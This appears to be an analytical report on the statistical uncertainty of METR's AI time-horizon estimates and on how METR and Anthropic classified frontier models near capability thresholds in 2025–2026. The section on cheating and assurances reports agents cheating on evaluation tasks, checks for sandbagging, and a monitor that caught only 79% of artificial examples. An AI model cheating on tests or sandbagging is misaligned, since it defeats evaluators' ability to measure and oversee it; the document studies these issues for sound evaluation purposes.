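An evaluator worried about autonomous replication might prefer a horizon at a much higher success rate than 50%. The logistic formula gives the 99% horizon as h divided by 99^(1/b), or about 19 seconds for Opus 4.6. But this figure depends almost entirely on the slope. If the 50% horizon stayed at 12 hours, a slope of 0.5 would give about four seconds and a slope of 0.7 about a minute.

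The slope comes mainly from tasks on which the model sometimes fails, and the same curve may not describe its rare failures on easy tasks. A model might fail 2% of all tasks for a reason unrelated to length, such as misreading an instruction, and it would then have no 99% horizon. To check whether the curve holds for easy tasks, evaluators would have to measure success rates near 99% directly.

METR estimates that this would take around 300 varied tasks in each band of task lengths. If each band covered one doubling, the range from one minute to 34 hours would have 11 bands and need about 3,300 tasks, more than 14 times as many as METR had in January. The tasks would have to be varied because a narrow set might leave out the kind of problem the agent fails at in actual use. For current models, many would also have to be very short, and METR finds such tasks harder to design and to time people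 on.

METR expects the true horizon at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. But both trends come from the same fitted curves, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had been measured separately.

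## Reanalyses of the time-horizon data

METR publishes the outcomes of its runs, so other people can recalculate the time horizons with a different curve, other tasks or other human times. The bootstrap does not measure how much these choices matter, because it applies the same analysis to every resample. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), a METR note by the statistician Alexander Barry, examines these choices. It focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was the longest at the time and therefore depended most on assumptions. The published estimate was 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

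### A penalty on steep curves

Until March 3, 2026, METR's software applied a penalty that grew with the square of the slope when it fitted a curve to a model's results. This technique, called regularization, is used to discourage extreme estimates, but METR had no good reason to pull its slopes towards zero and describes the penalty as a mistake.

The penalty made every curve slightly too flat. A flattened curve must still match the model's average success, so it pivots around a point near the middle of the suite. Strong models reach 50% on tasks longer than that, so flattening lengthens their estimated 50% horizons, while it shortens those of weak models. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. For Opus 4.6, the estimate fell from about 14.5 hours to 12, which is a small change compared with the width of the interval.

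### How easy tasks affect the far end of the curve

A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them anyway. These failures have a large influence because the fitted curve is the one that makes the results most probable. Suppose an agent fails one of ten runs on tasks where a steep curve predicts 99.9% success. A curve that predicted 90% would make this result 39 times as probable. The fitted curve is therefore flatter, which means it also declines more slowly on long tasks. If the suite has few tasks that the agent fails, there is little data to lower the curve at long task lengths, so the 50% horizon comes out too long and the 80% horizon too short.

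METR tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, which means the slope rose from about 0.6 to roughly 1. The same change did not substantially affect the 50% horizon of any other model.

METR then tried 11 other ways of fitting the results. One capped the predicted success rate at 99.5%, so that a rare failure on a trivial task would matter less. Another used a Weibull curve, which comes from the study of survival times. Others, such as a rolling average of success on tasks within a factor of two in length, assumed no formula. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A 35% cut would put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 7.8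 hours, which is inside its interval.

METR compared the methods by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting its results from the other families. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best. METR's figures imply that this curve gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8.4 hours, almost a third below the headline estimate.

### Results without the public tasks

About 15% of the suite's tasks are public, and a developer that trained on them could inflate its model's score. The public tasks include all five from RE-Bench, a set of long AI research problems in which the agent has to make something work as well as possible. When METR used only the private tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

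Four RE-Bench tasks account for nearly all of this drop. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its runs on them, and Opus 4.6 in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. One of the four is the shuffled-embeddings task. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also did particularly well on other optimisation problems, so METR thinks the scores are probably genuine.

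If the excluded tasks are the ones that most resemble AI research, the private-only figure is not clearly better, because an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can automate that research should hesitate to exclude them. The tasks are less relevant to autonomous replication, so the lower, private-only figure may be more informative for that purpose. Either way, removing a handful of tasks lowered the model's estimated time horizon by almost five hours.

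### Noise in human task times

METR measured the error in its human times by comparing different people's times for the same task, and experts' guesses with the times people later recorded. It concluded that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of guesses within a factor of four. Averaging several attempts reduces the error, but most of the longest tasks have no timed attempts to average.

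Such noise tends to exaggerate the length of the longest tasks. The task with the highest recorded time in a suite may be the longest, or its time may be overestimated, and often both are true. Noise also weakens the measured relation between length and success, which flattens the curve. Both effects lengthen the 50% horizons of the strongest models. As a rough check, METR capped task times at eight hours. This reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%, but some remained above eight hours, so a few greatly overestimated tasks cannot explain the high results.

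METR also used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the noise from the recorded times, but it is easy to add more and see what happens:

1. Multiply the task lengths by random factors about as variable as the errors already in them, with larger factors for guessed times than for measured ones.
2. Fit the curve again and record the horizon. Repeat this for 200 noisy versions of the data.
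3. Do the same with smaller and larger amounts of added noise.
4. Fit a trend to the results and extend it back to the point where there would be no noise at all.

If λ is the variance of the added noise, measured so that λ = 1 equals the noise already present, METR's trend is

horizon = published horizon × e^(cλ)

Here c is estimated from the simulations. The real data are at λ = 0, so noise-free data would be at λ = −1. For Opus 4.6, c is about 0.45, so doubling the noise would raise its horizon by about 57% on average, and removing the noise would lower it by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes.

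The correction is very uncertain because it extrapolates the trend beyond the data. When METR doubled the noise, the horizon increased by between 0% and 150%. Reversing those effects gives a correction of between 0% and 60%. For models before Opus 4.5, the noise made little difference to 50% horizons.

The table shows how the corrections combine for Opus 4.6. The first column of results is partly worked out from METR's percentages.

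| Curve | All tasks | All tasks, noise removed | Private tasks, noise removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes | 12.0 hours | 7h 38m | 5h 20m |
| Logistic, capped at 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 7h 4m | 5h 9m |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 7h 51m | 5h 36m |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6h 49m | 5h 13m |

Removing the noise brings the four curves much closer together, which suggests that they differed mainly in their sensitivity to it. METR concludes that reasonable choices generally leave the estimate inside the published interval. This holds for each change on its own, but with two changes together, all four estimates are close to the interval's lower end, which Cotra reports as 5.3 hours, and two are slightly below it.

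Checking whether a new estimate falls inside the interval is also a weak test, because each new estimate has its own sampling error. If the 5h 20m estimate had the same relative lower-side error as the original, its interval would start at about 2.3 hours.

### Errors shared by every task

Errors that differ randomly from task to task largely average out, so including them widened ErnestScribbler's intervals by only 14%. If the 14% is measured on a logarithmic scale, an interval that extended a factor of two either side of the estimate would now extend a factor of 2.2.

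An error that affects every task in the same direction does not average out. According to ErnestScribbler, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were, as a group, faster or slower than the intended professionals by as much as one person typically differs from another. METR's measurements of repeated attempts imply a similar typical difference between people, a factor of about 2.2. METR's published intervals do not include an error of this kind, and its effect could be as large as that of the choice of tasks.

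Including the failed human attempts that METR leaves out would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a person giving up after three hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. This adjustment works in the opposite direction from the noise correction, and if the two simply multiplied, the noise-adjusted estimate for Opus 4.6 would return to between 10 and 11 hours. Most of the changes METR tried lowered the strongest models' 50% horizons, but the true figures are not necessarily lower.

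### Letting difficulty depart from human time

Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty, using METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve made of several polynomial pieces that join smoothly. They allowed the spline to bend but not to turn downwards, so a longer task could never be easier on average. METR had tried splines too, but with a separate one for each model, which left few data for each. Nguyen and Fithian fitted one spline for all the models:

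log odds of success = a − b × f(log₂ t)

In this formula, a is the model's ability, b is a slope common to all models, t is the time the task takes a human, and f is the spline.

Their fuller analysis also uses item-response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Students' raw scores depend on which questions they get, so the method estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, from all the right and wrong answers. Here the AI models are the students and METR's tasks are the questions. The analysis estimates a task's difficulty from how long it takes humans, its family and how all the models did on it, so two one-hour tasks can have different difficulties.

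The analysis also accounts for the similarity of repeated runs. If tasks differed only in how long they take humans, a model's runs at a task should all have ended the same way in about 60% of cases, but they did so in 83%. Additional runs at a task therefore add less information than the logistic fit assumes, so Nguyen and Fithian give them less weight.

They found that difficulty rises steadily with human time except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On task families left out of the fit, both of their methods predicted better than the logistic curve on all 12 scores they used. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. Some of these models' new horizons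 fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the curves almost coincide.

The ability scores from the item-response analysis, once rescaled, match the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the new horizons do. METR's chart therefore ranks and spaces the models well by general ability on the suite, even where its conversion of ability into minutes is wrong. A threshold stated in hours, however, depends on that conversion.

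Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising steadily with task length beyond 30 hours, where their data end. If the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November include another range where difficulty stays flat, a small improvement in a model could add days to its measured horizon.

### Disagreement about the 80% horizon

Jonas Moss also applied item-response theory to METR's data in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), and distinguished two meanings of an 80% horizon. The first is the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of solving a task of average difficulty. The second is the length at which it solves 80% of randomly chosen tasks, including unusually hard ones. For what appears to be Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's analysis gives about 110 minutes under the first meaning and 5 minutes under the second. METR's figure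 was 42 minutes.

Moss and Barry both think the second meaning is the one that matters in practice. But Barry's Bayesian analysis gave recent models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspects that Moss's result is so low because it treats guessed human times like measured ones, so that errors in the guesses look like real differences in difficulty. Until more of the longest tasks have measured times, 80% horizons may be wrong by a factor of several in either direction, which is a serious problem for using them to measure reliability.

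### Conclusions drawn from 14 tasks

The strongest outside criticism concerns the tasks more than the statistics. *How to game the METR plot* (2025), by a blogger called shash42, points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR's suite then had only 14 tasks. People were using the results to revise their forecasts of AI progress and, shash42 suspects, to make large investments.

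A few tasks can substantially change a model's estimated horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its estimated 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it solved none of the six tasks lasting two to four hours. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, which shash42 thinks Anthropic may have avoided in training for safety reasons. The subjects of the tasks were also public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar contests and machine-learning problems. It might do so unintentionally, because developers want models to have these skills anyway.

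The post's further claim, that the logistic curve makes steady exponential growth almost inevitable, has held up less well. A METR employee replaced the logistic curve with a straight line and still found exponential growth, and a commenter who used only tasks close to each possible horizon found wider intervals but a similar trend. The employee attributes the growth to METR's tasks being spread fairly evenly over the logarithm of the time humans take, and to models' average scores on them rising at a steady rate.

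The same reasoning explains why small differences in score become large differences in hours. Another commenter noted that Opus 4.5 had an average score of 75% and o3 had 66%, but Opus 4.5's time horizon was about three times as long as o3's.

METR's Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original study, accepts much of the criticism. Kwa had no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Kwa considered the most important results to be the long-run growth rate and the date at which the trend would reach month-long tasks, not the exact horizon of any one model. This is a good answer to doubts that AI is improving quickly, but it concedes that the estimates may be too imprecise to show whether a particular model has passed a particular threshold.

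### Why the growth rate is more stable than the level

The growth rate depends on the ratios between models' horizons, so an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change it. Even an error that grows with task length has a limited effect. METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If the longest tasks' times were wrong by a factor of 2.3 and the shortest were right, the range would change by 1.2 doublings, or 9%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. Moss's very different method gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval from 3.7 to 5.1, which matches METR's estimate of 131 days.

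These analyses share tasks and runs, so they confirm each other less strongly than separate experiments would. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) notes that even METR's old and new data sets have 1,707 runs in common. METR has found similar exponential trends on benchmarks in other fields. A critic writing at Transformer, an AI newsletter, objects that many of those benchmarks also rely on guesses about how long tasks take humans, and that developers train for all of them, so they could share the same errors.

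Some changes do affect the estimated growth rate. When METR enlarged its task suite, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows.

The definition of the horizon matters even more. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed, and finds a doubling time of 1.9 months instead of 6.8 months over the same period. That horizon would become infinite once a model was more reliable than people at every task length, so it grows faster as models approach that point.

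Forecasts also remain uncertain even when the past trend is well measured. Moss found that steady exponential growth and accelerating growth fit the data about equally well. The average predicted date for a one-month horizon is September 2028 with steady growth and November 2027 with one form of accelerating growth. For a 125-year horizon, the dates are July 2032 and December 2029.

Uncertainty about the level of the time horizon still makes threshold decisions difficult. If a safety policy set its threshold at a 50% horizon of eight hours, METR's headline estimate would put Opus 4.6 above it, and the shared-slope curve would put it narrowly above. Using only private tasks or removing the noise would put it below. All of these estimates would put it above a four-hour threshold. On METR's trend, the gap between 12 hours and 5 hours 20 minutes corresponds to about five months of progress. A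 developer could therefore be fairly confident that its models would pass eight hours within several months without knowing whether its current model already had.

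## Models classified near a threshold, 2025 to 2026

Evaluators have had to classify models using estimates this imprecise. In 2025, METR tried to rule out dangerous capabilities in two OpenAI models by leaving a wide margin below the level it considered dangerous. Anthropic first relied on test suites, then on a broader argument that included internal data and a staff survey. Its latest decision, in November 2026, relied on a forecast.

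### METR's allowance for models stronger than GPT-5

Because an AI company can use a model internally for some time before outsiders see it, METR assessed GPT-5 together with the models that OpenAI might soon develop from it. METR estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and considered it very unlikely that "further incremental development" would lead to automated AI research or rogue replication.

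METR counted a new model as incremental if it improved on GPT-5 by no more than GPT-5 had improved on o3, with no important change in its architecture or in what it could access. On METR's suite at the time, o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes, so an incremental model's horizon could be up to about 1.5 times GPT-5's, or half a doubling. METR had two estimates of how long horizons took to double, four months and seven months. At those rates, OpenAI could have reached the limit in two to four months.

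METR later acknowledged that this definition risked being circular. If evaluators define safe progress by its size, they can't tell a developer how long their conclusion will hold, because nobody knows in advance how capable the next model will be. METR's next report covered a period of six months instead.

### Projecting GPT-5.1-Codex-Max forward

METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 2 hours 42 minutes (interval 75 to 350 minutes), was 18% longer than GPT-5's and in line with the trend. To find an upper bound for OpenAI's models over the following months, METR extended its bootstrap into the future:

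1. Resample the data and calculate both the model's horizon and the growth rate of OpenAI's horizons over the past few years.
2. Treat the model as if it were 60 days older, in case OpenAI had been using something similar internally.
3. Extend the resampled horizon forward at the resampled growth rate.
4. Repeat this many times and, for each future date, take the 97.5th percentile of the projected horizons.

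By April 2026, the 97.5th percentile was 13 hours 25 minutes. A simpler calculation gives a sense of how cautious this was. With the 60 days included, the projection covers about seven months of growth, from mid-September to mid-April:

| Starting horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2h 42m (estimate) | 5h 24m | 9h 5m |
| 5h 50m (upper end of interval) | 11h 40m | 19h 37m |

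METR thought most reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours. All the projections in the table do, although the one that combines the highest starting point with the faster growth rate comes very close. METR's bound is lower than that projection because few of its resamples combine such extreme values.

The growth rate was the weaker assumption. After enlarging its suite two months later, METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, even the central estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes would have reached 14 hours by mid-April, slightly above METR's upper bound.

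OpenAI's measured progress stayed within the bound, at least at first. METR later estimated time horizons of about six and a half hours for both GPT-5.2, released in December, and GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February. But METR could not have cleared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, also released in February, by its method, because the upper end of the model's interval was 66 hours, already above 20 hours before any projection.

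### The meaning of a 20-hour ceiling

A model with a 50% horizon just below METR's 20-hour ceiling would still complete many long tasks. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, which gives its curve a slope of about 0.8. With that slope, a model with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes has a 16% chance of completing a 20-hour task, and a model with a 50% horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes has a 42% chance.

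The safety margin therefore depends on an argument about real work. METR reasoned that reviewing, correcting and understanding an agent's code probably takes more than 10% of the time a person would need to write it, at least in some areas. If people still had to do all of this, AI could not make them ten times as fast, even if it wrote the code instantly. A tenfold speed-up would require agents reliable enough to work with very little supervision.

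METR also relied on the gap between benchmarks and real work. In its study of experienced open-source developers in early 2025, AI raised productivity little or not at all, even on short tasks, although the best models already had time horizons of about an hour. If this gap narrowed, a 20-hour ceiling would be less cautious.

METR had very little direct evidence about tasks longer than 20 hours. It tried GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on two, a program that tells users when and where to stargaze and a text-based adventure game. The model failed all five attempts at each task, including three by an early version of the model. Five failures at one task are compatible with a success rate of up to 45% on that task. Two tasks, as a sample of all 20-hour tasks, are compatible with almost any success rate below 78%.

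The main suite was also approaching its limit. METR calculated the horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent on each task. This horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without seven tasks that METR considered faulty. Both figures overestimate any real agent's horizon because they are based on the luckiest results. They also roughly indicate the longest horizon the suite could measure, and the projected bound of 13 hours 25 minutes was already in that range.

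### Cheating, scaffolds and assurances

A few disputed runs greatly affected the upper end of the interval. A language model searched 385 runs for signs of cheating and flagged 27, of which people confirmed 14. When METR re-scored those 14 as failures, the upper end fell from about 10 hours to 6. The search had caught 95% of known cases in an earlier test, so if it did equally well here, it probably missed only about one.

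Counting the cheating runs as successes and removing the faulty tasks raised the estimate to 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours. METR called this "still far from concerning" because even the upper end was below 20 hours. But METR's conclusion also covered the next six months, and a horizon of 17.4 hours that doubled every four months would pass 20 hours in less than a month. The combined adjustment probably overstates the model's capability, because it counts cheating as success and because METR looked for faulty tasks only among the model's failures, so removing them could only raise the estimate.

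The choice of scaffold mattered even more. With Codex instead of METR's own scaffold, the estimated horizon was less than an hour, about a third of the main result. A scaffold better than METR's may also exist.

METR asked OpenAI for information that could reveal errors of this kind. OpenAI gave it these assurances, among others:

- OpenAI had shared any internal tools or techniques known to improve the model's performance drastically.
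- It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results.
- The model's abilities were consistent with the growth in the computing power used to train it.
- Training had not directly pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
- OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety work or evaluations.

OpenAI also shared confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour bound, which made METR more confident in it. METR did not verify any of the assurances and assumed they were true.

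METR considered whether the model was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. It thought the model could probably recognise its tasks as tests. METR examined 81 records of the model's reasoning and found no sign of sandbagging, but its automatic monitor had caught only 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test. METR called this evidence weak and gave more weight to the agreement between its results, other benchmarks and OpenAI's expectations.

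The evaluation took about two weeks. On November 12, METR learned that a bug might have affected the version it was testing, and it repeated its main tests. Two days later, it sent OpenAI a preliminary report. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published version, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR warned readers not to treat the arrangement as robust formal oversight.

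Sampling error alone did not undermine METR's conclusion that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed low risk, because the whole interval was well below 20 hours. METR's conclusion about the next six months was much less secure, because it also depended on the growth rate, the unverified assurances and the absence of a breakthrough.

### From test scores to a broader argument at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under an earlier version, the company could deploy a model with its existing safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds. If a model had passed a threshold, Anthropic first had to add stronger safeguards and check that the model did not need even stronger ones.

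A model just below a threshold was in neither group. On a literal reading, a score below the threshold was not enough for Anthropic to keep its existing safeguards. Anthropic also needed a margin, as METR did, and had to judge how large it should be.

Test suites became less helpful for this judgment as models improved. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported that all its tests of AI research ability were close to saturation. In an Anthropic survey, staff who used the model heavily estimated that it multiplied their productivity by a median of two and a mean of more than three.

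The gap between the median and the mean shows that a few people gave much higher answers than the rest. The survey drew on staff's experience of real research, which test suites only imitate, but staff had to guess how long their work would have taken without AI. Earlier METR research found that people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic combined several kinds of evidence about Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal AI research suites, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and another staff survey. Most of this evidence was not public, although Anthropic had shared some of it with METR.

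In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR considered the survey weak evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample, wording and coarse questions. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked a possible intermediate stage, in which AI greatly accelerates research but cannot yet fully automate it.

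This second objection applies at any sample size. Even a survey of every employee could show that the model could not replace a researcher without showing whether it had made research much faster. Evaluators would need a different measurement for that.

METR criticized Anthropic for not presenting good enough evidence that Opus 4.6 was below a threshold. Neither objection shows that the model was above one, a distinction that matters when a model is near a threshold.

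### A threshold for the rate of progress

Anthropic introduced a new version of its policy in February 2026. The company said it could not yet specify in detail which evaluations would determine whether a model had passed a threshold, and that developers should instead make a strong argument for safety. This approach avoids classifying a model by a score that is no longer very informative, but it makes the decision harder for outsiders to check.

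Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July 8, gives two ways to meet the threshold for automated AI research. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). The other is a doubled rate of progress, which the policy calls "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic compares this rate with the rate it would expect without significant contributions from AI, and with the fastest rate it has sustained without them over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to accelerate progress even more if it continues.

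The policy requires only that automation plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling, which is a low standard of proof. It sets no comparable standard for the doubling itself, such as a minimum probability that the rate of progress has doubled. Two people could therefore agree on an estimate and its error and still disagree about whether Anthropic has met the threshold.

In Anthropic's example of doubling the rate of progress, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold over some period, for a ninefold total gain. Doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold gain over the same period. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold. Since 27 is 3³, they would have to advance three times as fast as usual.

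Cotra's square-root rule for research labour can turn this into a formula. If AI makes researchers L times as fast and computing power grows at its usual rate, then

speed-up of overall progress = (1 + √L) / 2

| Speed-up of researchers | Speed-up of overall progress |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 times | 1.4 times |
| 9 times | 2.0 times |
| 12 times | 2.2 times |

The median answer in the Opus 4.5 survey, taken at face value, would imply only about 20% faster progress. By autumn 2026, according to Cotra, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, which would pass the threshold.

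Taking the square root reduces the effect of errors in such reports. If staff reported a ninefold speed-up and were wrong by a factor of two in either direction, overall progress would be between 1.6 and 2.6 times as fast as normal, which is still too wide a range to tell whether progress has doubled. The formula also ignores that new ideas are getting harder to find.

### METR's estimate of the acceleration

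METR's evaluations of OpenAI's models measured what one agent could do. To measure acceleration, evaluators have to compare many models released over several years. They fit one trend to the older models and another to the newer ones, then divide the newer slope by the older one. Each model is in effect a single observation, so rerunning a model on the same tasks does little to improve the acceleration estimate once the model's score is reasonably precise.

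Errors in both slopes affect the ratio. If the older slope has a standard error of 10% and the newer one 15%, and the errors are independent, the ratio has a standard error of about √(0.10² + 0.15²), or 18%. Its 95% interval extends a factor of about 1.4 in either direction, so an estimate of twofold acceleration would have an interval from 1.4 to 2.8.

METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and interviewed employees about 15 times. METR accepted no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The public part of the analysis uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

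These are the main estimates of how much faster capabilities have improved since October 2025:

| Basis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times |

METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. This range is a judgment that accounts for more than sampling error, although *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) presents it as a confidence interval. The range is more useful than the statistical interval because the choice of analysis alone can lower the estimate to 1.1.

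Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the result for all developers. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores indicated, which would make the acceleration partly an illusion. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. More tests of the newest model would not distinguish between these explanations, because the first is about the earlier models' scores.

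The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz notes that it was about 1.7 before METR added Anthropic's recent internal models, which raised it to 1.9. Outsiders who could test only released models would have seen less acceleration. The result also surprised some forecasters, including Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year.

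METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps 80%, but considered this figure very uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial increase in late 2025. Even a much smaller contribution from AI would satisfy Anthropic's condition about the cause.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public cannot check it. Anthropic redacted the evidence to avoid helping other developers accelerate. Even with full access, researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

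### A result of 1.97 and a threshold of 2

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had accelerated progress by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

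METR used figures from the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97. If that estimate had the same relative error as METR's later AECI result, its 95% interval would run from about 1.6 to 2.9. Someone with no strong prior view about the rate of progress would then put the chance that it had at least doubled at a little under one half. Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance somewhat.

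Describing a factor of 1.97 as "less than two" is accurate but hides how close the decision was. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low. It also considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning.

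*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then. This is consistent with METR's finding, since a model can plausibly be above a threshold but more likely be below it. The disagreement was about how Anthropic should have described an uncertain result, and the policy does not settle that.

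### Meeting the threshold on a forecast

Zinner compares the securities filings in which Anthropic revised its position before its stock market listing. On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold.

On November 9, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its report on the model's abilities and safety. Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. The next day, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. The announcement was in another amendment to its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public.

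The two statements are compatible because the policy covers progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it observes. Forecasting also avoids the delay in measuring trends. By the time several new models show that progress has accelerated, the research that produced them is over, and the company may already be using stronger models.

However, a forecast is harder to check. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not name the future models it meant, or give the size or date of the acceleration it expected. METR saw some of Anthropic's forecasts but could not publish them. As a result, there is no public uncertainty interval for the quantity on which Anthropic based its decision.

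Cotra thinks Anthropic did not need a forecast. From METR's findings and the wording of the policy, she concludes that progress had already doubled and the threshold had been crossed. The central estimate of about two supports her conclusion, but the statistical interval and METR's wider range both include values well below the threshold. The observed data alone could neither confirm nor rule out the doubling.

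Meeting the threshold did not commit Anthropic to a pause. Under its policy, it plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse comprehensive records of its AI development, assess its models' alignment systematically and publish risk reports for outside review. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, including security strong enough to protect models from very capable attackers, but does not promise to adopt them if other companies don't. As of the November 10 filing, Anthropic was still evaluating the implications of its decision.

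## How interval width should move a decision when the two errors cost different amounts

Anthropic's policy does not state how probable a doubling of progress must be before the company treats the threshold as met. A developer can derive that minimum probability from how harmful each of the two possible errors would be. It then has to estimate how likely its model is to be above the threshold, which depends on both the point estimate and the width of the interval.

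### The decision cut-off

Let p be the probability that a model is above the threshold, C(FN) the cost of a false negative (a miss) and C(FP) the cost of a false positive (a false alarm). If the developer treats the model as above the threshold, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C(FP). If it treats the model as below, its expected cost is p × C(FN). Treating the model as above is cheaper when

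p > C(FP) / (C(FP) + C(FN))

The right-hand side is the decision cut-off. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule and points out that acting on the less likely possibility can be the best decision. For example, a bank may reasonably refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate, because a fraud would cost it far more than an annoyed customer.

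If a miss is R times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off probability is 1 / (1 + R). It is 50% when the two errors are equally bad, 9% when a miss is ten times as bad, and 1% when a miss is 100 times as bad.

Elkan also warns against measuring different costs from different baselines. Suppose safeguards cost S, a dangerous model without them would do harm H, and the safeguards prevent a share e of that harm. A developer that applies them pays S whether or not the model is dangerous. A false alarm costs S, and a miss costs eH − S, because the developer saves the price of the safeguards. The cut-off simplifies to S / (eH). Safeguards that prevent half the harm therefore have twice the cut-off of equally expensive ones that prevent all of it. A developer with weak safeguards has less reason to apply them to a doubtful model and more reason to look for better ones.

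### What a wider interval changes

Suppose the threshold is a 50% time horizon of 16 hours and a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm. Both figures are illustrative. Suppose too that the error is lognormal, which means that an estimate is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by it. If the 95% interval extends a factor of f either side of the estimate, then

P(above) = Φ(1.96 × ln(estimate / threshold) / ln f)

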